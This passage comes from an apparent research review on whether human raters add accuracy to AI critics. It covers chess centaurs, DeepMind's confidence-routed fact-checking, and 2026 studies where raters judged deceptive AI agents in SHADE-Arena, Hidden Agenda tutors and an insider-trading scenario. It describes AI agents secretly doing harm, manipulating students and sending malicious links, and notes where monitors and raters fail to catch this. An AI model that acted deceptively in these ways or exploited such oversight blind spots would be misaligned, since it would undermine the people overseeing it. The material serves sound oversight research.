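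People can also learn to work with a stronger AI in two different ways. They may learn to defer to it, which removes the loss but can't make the team better than the AI alone. Or they may learn where it fails, which can help the team outperform it. Berger and colleagues had item-by-item data for three of the studies and found that people moved towards the better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals, which sounds more like deference.

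Raters who produce training data are in a worse position than the participants in these experiments, because often nobody knows the correct answer. A developer could mix in outputs with planted errors, to give raters the kind of feedback that participants had in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Raters would then learn how reliable the critic is on planted errors, but those errors may not resemble the ones it misses in real work.

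### When a second machine would help more than a person

Another approach takes the decision about how much to trust the AI away from the person. The human and the AI judge each item separately and state their confidence, and a formula combines their answers. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to work out how far apart in ability the two can be before combining their answers stops helping.

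In about 29,000 judgements, 145 people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same photographs. The researchers then combined the answers in pairs: a person with a network, two people, or two networks. They counted a mixed pair as complementary only if it beat both of the other kinds. This is a demanding test because a network has to gain more from a human partner than from a second network.

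Confidence ratings contributed substantially to the accuracy of mixed pairs. On the noisiest photographs, these pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the formula used only the category each party had chosen. This rose to 74.8% when the formula also used both parties' confidence and corrected for the categories each tended to confuse.

In the mathematical model behind the formula, each party gives every category a score, and the score for the right category tends to be higher. Let h be the size of that advantage for the human and m its size for the machine, both measured relative to the random noise in the scores, which the simplest version takes to be equal for both. Let ρ be the correlation between the two parties' scores. The accuracy of the pair then increases with

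(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

while for the machine alone the corresponding quantity is m². Subtracting one from the other gives the human's contribution:

(h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²)

The human's contribution is never negative, so an ideal formula never does worse than the machine alone. The formula has an advantage over a real person because it can give a weak opinion very little weight. But the contribution shrinks quickly as the machine pulls ahead. With ρ at about 0.33, as Steyvers and colleagues estimated, the pair's quantity is 50% higher than the machine's alone if the human is as good as the machine. It is only 3% higher if h is half of m, and if h falls to a third of m, the human adds practically nothing.

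For two similar machines, the quantity is 2m² / (1 + σ), where σ is the correlation between them. Steyvers and colleagues put σ at about 0.71, because machines tend to make the same mistakes. With these values, a person is a better partner than a second machine only if h is at least 72% of m. If the machine is right on 90% of the photographs, the person must be right on roughly 70%. If human and machine scores were uncorrelated, 41% of m would be enough. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that complementarity occurs only within a relatively narrow range of accuracy differences, and that the width of this range depends heavily on how much the errors overlap.

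The calculation suggests that a developer with a strong critic could add a second critic instead of a human rater, an option most experiments leave out. Adding a rater may improve on the first critic alone and still be a worse investment than adding a critic from a different company.

The exact thresholds apply to these photographs, not to code review or fact-checking. The formula also requires estimating each party's reliability from items with known answers, and it assumes that reliability stays the same on new items. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* extends the method beyond images to language models, measuring a model's confidence by how predictable a piece of text is to the model.

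### What happened in chess as engines improved

None of this evidence tracks similar people as their AI improves. Chess comes closer, because people have worked with chess engines for decades, and in that time the engines have improved enormously while human players have not. But chess teams choose moves rather than criticise someone else's. Judging a move may be easier than finding one, so a person could remain useful as a critic for longer than as a player.

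Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed players to use any software. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that teams of people and engines, known as centaurs, consistently took first place, even though engines were already stronger than any human. Centaur players attributed part of their success to knowing their engine's strengths and weaknesses.

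Tournament wins may overstate the advantage centaurs had over engines, even at the centaurs' peak. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a stronger engine from 2013 to grade 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Centaurs produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger engine's choice of move. When performances were ranked by average error size instead, centaurs did slightly worse than the engines.

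Shoresh and Loewenstein then simulated what happens when only the machine improves. They replaced the human with Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. If the two proposed different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against another engine, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

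When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone averaged 0.40 points per game and Leela 0.35. With a powerful chess engine as manager, the team averaged 0.50 at most, although that engine would have averaged 0.94 playing for itself. The team did better, averaging 0.54, with a manager that never saw the proposed moves and had learned only from results which partner to trust in which positions. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that the powerful engine chose moves that were good only if a player of its own strength followed them up.

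They also built an approximate oracle router, which played out the rest of the game after each proposed move and chose the move that led to the better result. It averaged 0.80, so even the best realistic manager achieved only part of what the partners could do together.

The next experiments kept Maia the same but replaced Leela with three progressively stronger versions, and the opponent was stronger each time. Both managers still did better than Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the other two. The near-oracle continued to beat Leela by a considerable margin while rarely choosing Maia's move.

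As in the invented example of the improving AI, the managers could no longer pick out the weaker partner's good moves without also accepting too many bad ones. The near-oracle's results probably overstate how much the weaker partner could still add, because it had access to the opponent's exact replies. Maia also couldn't question the engine or notice a pattern in its errors, as a human partner might.

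Real players have gone through something similar in correspondence chess, where games can last for years and the rules allow engines, so almost every serious competitor is now a human-engine team. According to the correspondence chess organisation CCLA, 59% of games in the 2007–10 world championship final were drawn, compared with 93% in the 2017–19 final. The 2020–22 final had slightly fewer draws, mainly because one player lost 13 of 16 games, and ten players shared the title in the final after that.

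In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), who won the 2020–22 final, describes what the human used to contribute. In one earlier game, engines recommended a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards won with a different rook move, whose benefits lay too far ahead for the engines of the time to detect. Such chances have become rare since neural-network engines arrived. Edwards took the title with two wins, one of them from a clerical error. In another game in that final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn. He thought he could force the next advance too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the game ended in a draw.

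The draws are only indirect evidence, because these teams play each other and not an engine alone. They suggest it now makes little difference which human is on the team. But draws would also become more common if the teams played too well to make losing mistakes.

People may still contribute in a different role. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, review evidence from human, centaur (human-plus-engine) and engine tournaments. They report that chess skill predicts results less well once strong engines are involved, and that skill at choosing and configuring engines begins to matter. They argue that a person working with a far stronger engine has fewer and fewer chances to improve its individual moves, but just as many to make them worse. Similarly, human raters would choose which critics to use, configure them and decide which outputs they review, instead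 of correcting their verdicts one by one.

Chess research offers less evidence on whether language models follow the same course. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 recent lines of work on chess, including 28 that involved language models, none of which tested whether a person and a model together could do better than either alone.

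## Fact-checking at Google DeepMind: giving people the cases the AI is unsure of

In most experiments on human-AI teams, the person makes every final decision, even on items where the AI is almost certain to be right. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead let an AI fact-checker decide the cases it was confident about and had people decide the rest. The AI was clearly more accurate than people overall, but the combination was more accurate than the AI alone.

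### The sentences and the AI rater

The raters checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In one example, someone asks why some lakes are green, and the rater checks the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three people with special training in fact-checking also judged every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the answer key.

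The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into separate factual claims and searches the web for each one. It quotes the results word for word, explains whether the quotations support each claim, and gives an overall verdict on the sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

Jain and colleagues ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. They took the majority verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. Because there were only two possible verdicts, confidence could range from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.

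The human raters were crowdworkers who could also search the web. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and a single human rater on 75.1%. The accuracy of a majority vote of several raters fell between the two. Jain and colleagues give two figures for it, 80.6% and 84.7%.

### Routing by confidence

The routing rule keeps the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise uses the majority verdict of the human raters. The best threshold was 0.62, so the raters decided the verdict on a sentence when the AI's runs split about 20 to 13 or more evenly.

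This sent 280 sentences to human raters. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, and the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%. The counts below are calculated from these percentages.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI alone, correct | Routed team, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 169 | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

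The gain of 1.6 percentage points is small, but it is complementarity.

This works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy, as it did here. The low-confidence sentences were only 15% of the total but contained 111 of the AI's 236 errors. If confidence had been unrelated to accuracy, the AI would have scored about 88% on those 280 sentences too, and replacing its verdicts would have lowered accuracy. On a wider mix of tasks, Xu and colleagues found that confidence was distributed similarly over right and wrong answers, and routing gained only 0.4 points.

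Jain and colleagues say that routing needs a well-calibrated AI, meaning one that is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. This requirement is slightly stronger than necessary, because routing only needs the AI to be less confident where it is more often wrong. If its confidence were ten points too high on every sentence, a developer could raise the threshold by ten points and send people exactly the same cases.

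Human accuracy also has to fall less than the AI's on the same sentences. The AI scored 27 points lower on the low-confidence sentences than it did overall, while the human majority scored 9 or 13 points lower, depending on which overall figure is right. The human drop could have been just as large, since an obscure claim with contradictory sources can make the AI's runs disagree and confuse people just as badly.

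Routing by confidence cannot catch the other 125 errors, which the AI made with confidence above 0.62. Even if people had judged their 280 sentences perfectly, the team would have reached only 93.5%. A higher threshold would send people some of these errors, but many more correct verdicts along with them. In later experiments, the best threshold was never above 0.75. The confident errors may also be among the more harmful, since a falsehood repeated on many websites could easily produce the same wrong verdict in every run.

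### What to show the rater

People might do better on the difficult sentences if they could see some of the AI's work, but earlier research had given reason to be careful about which parts to show. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked claims using a search engine or a language model's explanations. They relied too much on the explanations when the explanations were wrong.

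Jain and colleagues could separate the AI's output into search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. They compared ten groups of raters, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and eight saw different parts of the output. The last group saw a "debate" made up of two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. All the assisted groups were warned that the AI could be wrong.

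The table gives the accuracy of single raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the groups. I worked out the 45% from the other two figures in its row.

| What the rater saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

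Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped where the AI was right and did not reduce accuracy where it was wrong. When the AI's reasoning and verdicts were added, people over-relied on them. They moved towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their losses on the sentences it got wrong cancelled most of their gains on the sentences it got right.

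Showing the AI's overall verdict with its confidence also caused over-reliance, even without any reasoning. The verdict alone had no statistically significant effect on raters' accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong. The same was true of the debate and of search results without the selected quotations, but these two also didn't help on sentences the AI got right, so raters may have ignored them. The debate had twice as much text as any other display, and nobody had trained the AI to argue for both sides.

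Showing raters only the evidence worked well, plausibly because the AI was better at finding information than at drawing conclusions from it. The AI might find the right web page and then misread it. A rater who sees only the quotation benefits from the search without seeing the mistaken conclusion. This matters most for the sentences routed to people, because the AI's conclusions about them are often wrong. On high-confidence sentences, some other displays worked better than evidence alone, but there the AI was more accurate than the people it was assisting. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers should test a form of assistance on the cases that people will receive.

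The evidence did little to help people catch the AI's mistakes, though. About five of the six points it added came from sentences where the AI was right and unaided raters had often been wrong. This helps the routed team, which has already discarded the AI's verdicts on these sentences, but it mostly recovers accuracy that the AI had to begin with.

Paying raters for accuracy did not solve over-reliance on the AI. In separate experiments, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Unaided raters with this incentive did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% instead of 61.4%), but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters on the sentences it got wrong. Every form of assistance also made raters slower.

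### What people do after seeing a verdict

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is safe to show people the AI's verdict if they then investigate for themselves. In the study, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and its supporting argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right but not always.

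GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants scored 74%, or 73% if they also had a list of research suggestions from GPT-4. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who found support for any part of GPT-4's argument took that as support for its conclusion.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI output. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was tiny and people were not assigned to it at random, but the pattern is what one would expect if GPT-4's answer helped the weakest participants and held back the strongest. Routing is meant to replace the AI's verdict with a better one, so a rater who is pulled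 towards the AI's answer is of little use for it.

Showing people arguments for both sides may help somewhat. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a chat model that was right on 75% of the questions. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better on questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Across both groups, people scored 71%, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

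There is also evidence that explanations do less harm when people can easily check the sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 crowdworkers an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with its certainty and two documents they could open. Some also saw a written explanation. The crowdworkers accepted 32% to 39% of the wrong verdicts, with no significant difference between those who saw an explanation and those who didn't.

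This conflicts with the Google DeepMind result less than it appears to. Everyone in the experiment by Warren and colleagues saw a verdict, so the experiment measured the effect of adding an explanation, not the effect of the verdict itself. Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so they could reject a suspicious verdict without working out the right answer. The explanations did change how people worked. Without one, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

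### Practised raters no longer needed the evidence

To take majority votes, Jain and colleagues next collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quoted evidence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 low-confidence sentences. Using those verdicts raised the human-AI team's overall accuracy to 91.3%, two points higher than with unaided raters.

But it isn't clear that the evidence accounts for both points. The unaided ratings came from the first experiment, while the assisted ones came from a later experiment that was open to everyone who had taken part before. Some of the assisted raters therefore had more practice, which the researchers acknowledge could have raised their accuracy.

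A third wave of experiments compared assisted and unaided raters more fairly, because both groups worked during the same period and came from the same, now more experienced, pool. Single unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the low-confidence sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly higher than the 73.3% that earlier raters scored with evidence.

Evidence made no significant difference to these practised raters' accuracy. The fullest display, which included the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. In the earlier wave, raters shown that display had scored slightly above unaided ones.

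The table shows how much people added to the AI's 87.7% when they decided the 280 low-confidence sentences. I calculated the first row from the accuracy of single raters in the second wave.

| Who decided the low-confidence sentences | Team's accuracy | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| One second-wave rater, unaided | 88.7% | 1.0 points |
| First-wave majority, unaided | 89.3% | 1.6 points |
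| Majority with evidence, open to earlier participants | 91.3% | 3.6 points |
| One third-wave rater, unaided | 89.7% | 2.0 points |
| Third-wave majority, unaided | 90.3% | 2.6 points |
| Third-wave majority, with evidence | 90.5% | 2.8 points |
| Third-wave majority, fullest display | 88.9% | 1.2 points |

The human contribution varied more than threefold across the rows, even though the AI, the sentences and the threshold were the same in each. What human raters add to this AI therefore depends on how practised they are, how many of them vote and what they see. If a developer tested the evidence display once and then kept it, it would eventually bring no clear improvement in accuracy but would still slow the raters down. Keeping the fullest display would make good raters worse.

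The third-wave majority votes also drew on fewer ratings, an average of 3.6 per sentence instead of 5.5, so the table probably understates how much people had improved. But some of the improvement may not be due to learning, since the people who kept coming back may have been better fact-checkers from the start.

### What the gain depends on

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it worked best on the same sentences they used to measure the team's accuracy, which they acknowledge as a key limitation. This makes the result look better than it would on new sentences, though probably not by much, since they adjusted only one number. The best thresholds in the third wave were similar, between 0.62 and 0.72, which is some evidence that the threshold suits different raters. But the third wave used the same sentences and AI verdicts, so it does not show that the threshold would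 suit new material.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a more careful way to choose a threshold for an AI judge. The developer first sets aside a sample of items with known answers. For each possible threshold, they count the errors among the verdicts the AI would keep, then calculate an upper limit on the true error rate in case the sample was unusually easy. They choose the threshold that lets the AI keep the most verdicts while this limit stays below a target, such as 10%.

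If the threshold is fixed in advance, the true error rate will be below the limit with, say, 95% confidence. Trying many thresholds on the same sample weakens the guarantee, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this. A threshold picked by hand or tuned only for accuracy has no such guarantee.

Badshah and colleagues' method limits the errors in the verdicts that the AI keeps, but it doesn't test whether people would judge the remaining items any better. They left those items out of the evaluation instead of giving them to human reviewers. A developer deciding whether to pay for raters would also need to measure human and AI accuracy on the items below the threshold.

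The human ratings at Google DeepMind also took a lot of time. Raters with evidence completed about 15 sentences an hour, so six ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take over 110 hours. The team got about 67 more sentences right than the AI alone, which works out to roughly an hour and 40 minutes of human work for each. If a single practised rater worked at a similar pace, they would gain about 38 sentences in some 20 hours, which is far less time per correction.

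The answer key is another possible weakness because it also came from people, who may have missed errors that the AI found. Jain and colleagues checked some of the key's verdicts and found them very accurate. But the AI's and the team's scores differed by only about 30 sentences in the first experiment, so a modest number of mistakes in the key could affect the comparison.

Fact-checking single sentences also suits this kind of routing unusually well. Each sentence gets one of two verdicts, so it is easy to measure how often the AI agrees with itself, and an ordinary person can often find the answer by searching the web. Routing is harder when a critic lists bugs in a program. A developer could send people the bugs the critic is unsure about, which would help remove false claims. But a bug the critic missed isn't on the list, so it has no confidence score that could flag it for human review.

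Finally, Jain and colleagues compared their human raters with only one AI rater, built on a model from 2024. They did not try sending the low-confidence sentences to a stronger AI. A second AI would have had to get 71.3% of those sentences right to match the first human majority, and 84.5% to match the majority with evidence. If a newer model could reach 84.5%, the developer could have had the same total of 91.3% without human raters.

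## Two studies of 2026 that tested human-AI teams on many oversight tasks

After the fact-checking experiment, two larger studies tested routing and assistance on a much wider range of tasks, including judging whether an AI agent is deceiving its user. Xu and colleagues published the first in May 2026, and Shi and colleagues published the second in October. Rishub Jain led both studies and was also the first author of the fact-checking study whose result they test. In both, routing between people and the AI added very little to what the better of the two could do alone.

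### Two ways of helping the rater

Both studies compared unaided raters with raters who had one of two kinds of assistance.

One kind of assistance shows the rater the AI's few most likely answers, with a short argument for each. If the AI's top answer is wrong, the right one may be next on the list, and the rater may recognise it. Xu and colleagues showed two answers from GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues showed as many as three from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they shuffled the answers and hid the AI's confidence so that raters could not simply pick its top answer.

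In the other kind, the AI breaks a question into smaller ones, answers those and estimates its confidence in each answer. The rater then answers the parts where the AI's confidence is low and can correct the others. For example, the question of who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born splits into two simple searches. In the May study, GPT-5-mini combined all the partial answers into a final one. In the October study, Gemini 3 Flash could split the unresolved parts again, and the rater decided the final answer.

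### Raters 19 points behind the AI

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested specialist science, and others required searching the web or reading a long story. For 306 of the questions, the rater read a conversation or a log of an AI agent's work and decided whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its final answer. At least three people also answered each question, and their majority answer counted as the human answer. The people were online workers with some experience of evaluating AI, but they were not experts in the subjects.

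The researchers left 300 simple factual questions out of the routing experiment because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing thresholds and the other 952 to test the routing rules. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of those 952, and the raters were right on 49.9%.

The raters were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 85 questions, or 8.9% of the total. An oracle router, which always chooses the correct answer when either side has it, would therefore have scored 77.8%. The best real rule scored 69.3%, 0.4 points more than GPT-5-mini alone.

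That is a gain of four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small. A standard significance test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, so a significant result was barely more likely with this effect than with none. Routing may have helped slightly, done nothing or done slight harm.

The rule was quite selective. It sent the raters 9 of the 85 questions that only they could get right. Since the net gain was four, it must also have sent them about five of the 266 questions that only the AI could get right. These were 11% of the first group and only 2% of the second, which was easily selective enough to produce a net gain even though the second group was about three times as large. The gain was small because the rule left the other 76 questions in the first group with the AI.

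### Why confidence missed the useful questions

GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 0.81 on questions that both it and the raters got right, 0.77 on those that only it got right, 0.65 on those that only the raters got right, and 0.52 on those that neither got right.

A threshold first sends people the questions the AI is least confident about, and these tend to be questions that people can't answer either. A threshold high enough to reach a typical question in the opportunity also sends people many questions that the AI already gets right. Even the best threshold, chosen with hindsight on the test questions, would have scored only 69.5%.

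On the deception questions, the AI's confidence did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, a useless measure of confidence is higher for the correct answer 50% of the time. GPT-5-mini's confidence was higher for the correct answer 51% of the time on the 306 deception questions, compared with 80% on a mixed set of 191 difficult questions. Xu and colleagues tried 39 measures in total, and none did noticeably better on deception, although they could calculate most of them for only 30 of the 306 questions.

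Better calibration would not fix this, because it adjusts all answers with the same confidence in the same way and can't show which of them are wrong.

This looks like a big missed chance, because deception questions made up 19% of the test but a third of the possible gain. The largest share came from SHADE-Arena, a set of logs in which an AI agent does an ordinary office task and may also secretly do something harmful. On these logs, an oracle router would have beaten GPT-5-mini by almost 22 points.

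I suspect that much of this was luck.

GPT-5-mini got 27 of the 64 SHADE-Arena questions wrong, and the raters were right on 14 of those. The questions were yes-or-no, so random guessing would have got about 13 or 14 of the 27 right. Across all 64 questions, the raters scored 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. With an oracle router, a lucky guess counts as a human contribution, but no real routing rule can identify the lucky guesses in advance.

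Hidden Agenda, a set of conversations in which an AI tutor may be pursuing a secret goal, provides better evidence of human skill. Raters scored 83% on these, slightly more than GPT-5-mini. Xu and colleagues read the conversations and found that people had caught social manipulation that GPT-5-mini missed, such as a tutor steering a student towards revealing a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini had caught suspicious links that people missed. The test included only 60 of these conversations, but the pattern suggests that a rule could route questions to people or to an AI based on their content, ignoring confidence.

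### Raters almost level with the AI

Shi and colleagues tested more questions, and their raters were much closer to the AI. They used 3,957 questions from eight datasets and collected answers from 416 people. In about half of the questions, raters judged an AI's behaviour or output, which is a critic's job. For example, they decided whether a message from an AI was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Most of the rest were about cultural knowledge or facts that people could look up.

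Three people answered each question unaided, and three more answered it with each kind of assistance. Each group's most common answer counted as the group's answer. The unaided groups were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%.

The next table compares the unaided raters with the AI in both studies.

| | GPT-5-mini, 952 questions | Sonnet 4.6, 3,957 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41.0% | 49.8% |
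| Only the raters right (opportunity) | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Neither right | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| Raters alone | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Oracle router | 77.8% | 78.0% |

In the second column, the raters' 62.5% is the 49.8% that both got right plus the 12.7% that only the raters got right. Sonnet's 65.3% is the same 49.8% plus the 15.5% that only Sonnet got right. The oracle router gets everything right except the 22.0% that both got wrong.

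The raters were right on only 36.7% of Sonnet's mistakes. If their errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, they would have been right on 62.5% of them, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%, nine percentage points higher than it was.

The two oracle routers score almost the same, but routing should have been far easier in the October study. The risk there was only 1.2 times the opportunity, compared with 3.1 times in the May study, so a routing rule could be much less selective and still produce a net gain.

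### Routing still gained little

Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations. Each combined a dataset, a way of measuring the AI's confidence, a way of calibrating it, and a pairing of one model with assisted or unaided raters. For each configuration, they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which biases the team's score upward. On average, the team still scored 0.3 points lower than the better of the human and the AI working alone.

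This comparison is demanding because a developer might not know in advance whether the human or the AI will be better. The result is slightly more favourable if we combine all 3,163 test questions and compare the team with Sonnet alone. A simple rule chose between the three raters and Sonnet's five attempts by picking the answer from whichever set agreed more. It scored 67.9%, against 67.0% for Sonnet and 64.6% for the raters. The 0.9-point gain over Sonnet was statistically significant, which makes this a case of complementarity, but an oracle router would have gained about 12 points.

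Almost all of the net gain came from two sets of factual questions. On one, made up of web-search questions, the rule raised accuracy from Sonnet's 81.2% to 85.8%. In the May study, too, web-search questions were the only kind on which routing achieved a substantial part of the possible gain. These results and the success at Google DeepMind suggest that routing by confidence works mainly for facts that people can look up.

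It worked much worse on safety. In one case, Sonnet wrongly accepted 39 unsafe household tasks on all five attempts, while the raters rightly refused them. The rule kept Sonnet's answer every time, because even three raters who all agreed could only tie with it.

Shi and colleagues also tried routing by content. They gave a language model instructions based on patterns from the May study, for example that people are better at spotting social manipulation. The model read each question and decided, before anyone answered, whether it should go to a person or the AI. Averaged across the datasets, this routing scored about one point less than the AI alone, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. On safety and deception tasks, content-based and confidence-based routing missed the same 59% of the available human corrections. The patterns from one set of tasks did not carry over well to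 another.

### Assistance removed the corrections that people could make

The most important result in the October study is the effect of assistance on the raters. I used the published figures to calculate the first column of this table and the opportunity with assistance.

| Raters' accuracy | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Overall | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% | 12.7% |
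| Shown Sonnet's top answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% | 7.1% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 13.2% |
| Given tasks split by Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% | 8.0% |

When Gemini split the tasks, raters became two points more accurate overall, but they improved on questions that Gemini already got right and corrected far fewer of its mistakes. An oracle router's score would have fallen from 76.6% to about 71.4%.

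A rater can improve on Gemini only when Gemini is wrong, and in those cases the assisted raters were right only about one time in five. Their agreement with Gemini could also give false reassurance, because it seems independent but is partly copied from Gemini's answers.

In one example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager that the tips had played a part in the decision. Raters judged whether this message was deceptive. The correct answer, according to the answer key, was that it was not, because the agent had disclosed the tips. All three unaided raters agreed. Three other raters saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers, including the claim that the agent was trying to hide its real reasons. All three called the message deceptive, though they were less confident than the unaided raters.

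Showing several answers was supposed to prevent this. But when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another listed answer was right, raters chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of deception questions, and 16% of the time when predicting which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't knowingly deferring to its ranking. Perhaps Sonnet's arguments for that answer were more persuasive, or the same wrong answers appealed to people too.

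Splitting the task was meant to reserve the uncertain parts for people, but on the cultural questions Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions. The raters mostly reviewed a chain of reasoning that Gemini had already completed.

### How far to trust the drop

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues recruited the unaided and assisted raters through separate studies, and their records do not show that people were assigned at random. On the household-robot tasks, for example, 11 raters worked unaided and 43 received split tasks. The two groups may have differed in ability or effort.

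Still, a weaker group would probably have done worse on every kind of question. The assisted raters did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if they were following it. Jain and colleagues had also found that seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters follow its mistakes.

Part of the harm may have come from bad suggestions, which a developer could improve. On the factual questions, the AI assisting the raters could not search the web, although the AI that wrote the answers being scored could. Raters who saw the assisting AI's top answers scored 26 points lower on the web-search questions than unaided raters.

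The May study did not find the same drop. Xu and colleagues tested assistance on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. When raters saw the model's top two answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong. The 5.3-point rise was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval ran from −2.2 to +12.7, which rules out a fall of around 15 points.

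The choice of questions may explain the difference. Unaided raters in the May study were right on only 19% of the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong, so there were fewer right answers that its suggestions could lead them to abandon. These were also questions where the model was unsure, and its second suggestion may have been correct more often. People still over-relied on the model, adopting one of its suggestions 61% of the time when its own answer was wrong.

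Splitting tasks failed in the May study for another reason. It helped with some questions that break naturally into separate searches, but it gave the wrong answer to all 17 test questions about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor teaching a student about gardening tried to get them to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so raters had no chance to notice the deception.

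The lost corrections had little effect on the teams' final accuracy in the October study. With Gemini and individual raters, routing to people with split tasks scored 0.5 points lower than routing to unaided people, which could easily be chance. With groups of three, it scored 0.5 points higher. The routing rules had missed most of the human corrections, so having fewer of them mattered less. With a better rule, the loss would lower accuracy more.

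### Adding a person or adding a second AI

As in the experiment with noisy photographs, one could add a second AI instead of a person. Shi and colleagues compared these options by measuring the correlation between errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means both parties fail on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between a model and the unaided raters.

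This made people the more promising partners, even though they were less accurate. On the test questions, an oracle router choosing between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, about 8 points more than Sonnet alone. An oracle router choosing between Sonnet and the raters would have scored 79.1%, about 12 points more than Sonnet alone. The raters corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

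However, this comparison assumes the best possible routing, and actual routing rules captured little of the human advantage. On the web-search questions, Sonnet and the raters together scored 85.8%, but Gemini alone scored 89.2%, so a developer would have done better to replace Sonnet with Gemini without hiring raters. Each human answer also took three people.

Oracle routers can exaggerate the value of extra AIs as well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. But a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the majority often agreed on a wrong answer. Some of the 98.4% is also luck, since 15 guesses at a multiple-choice question will often include the right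 answer.

### Whether models' errors are becoming more alike

If models make increasingly similar mistakes as they improve, a second AI will become less useful as a check on the first. Several studies have found signs of this.

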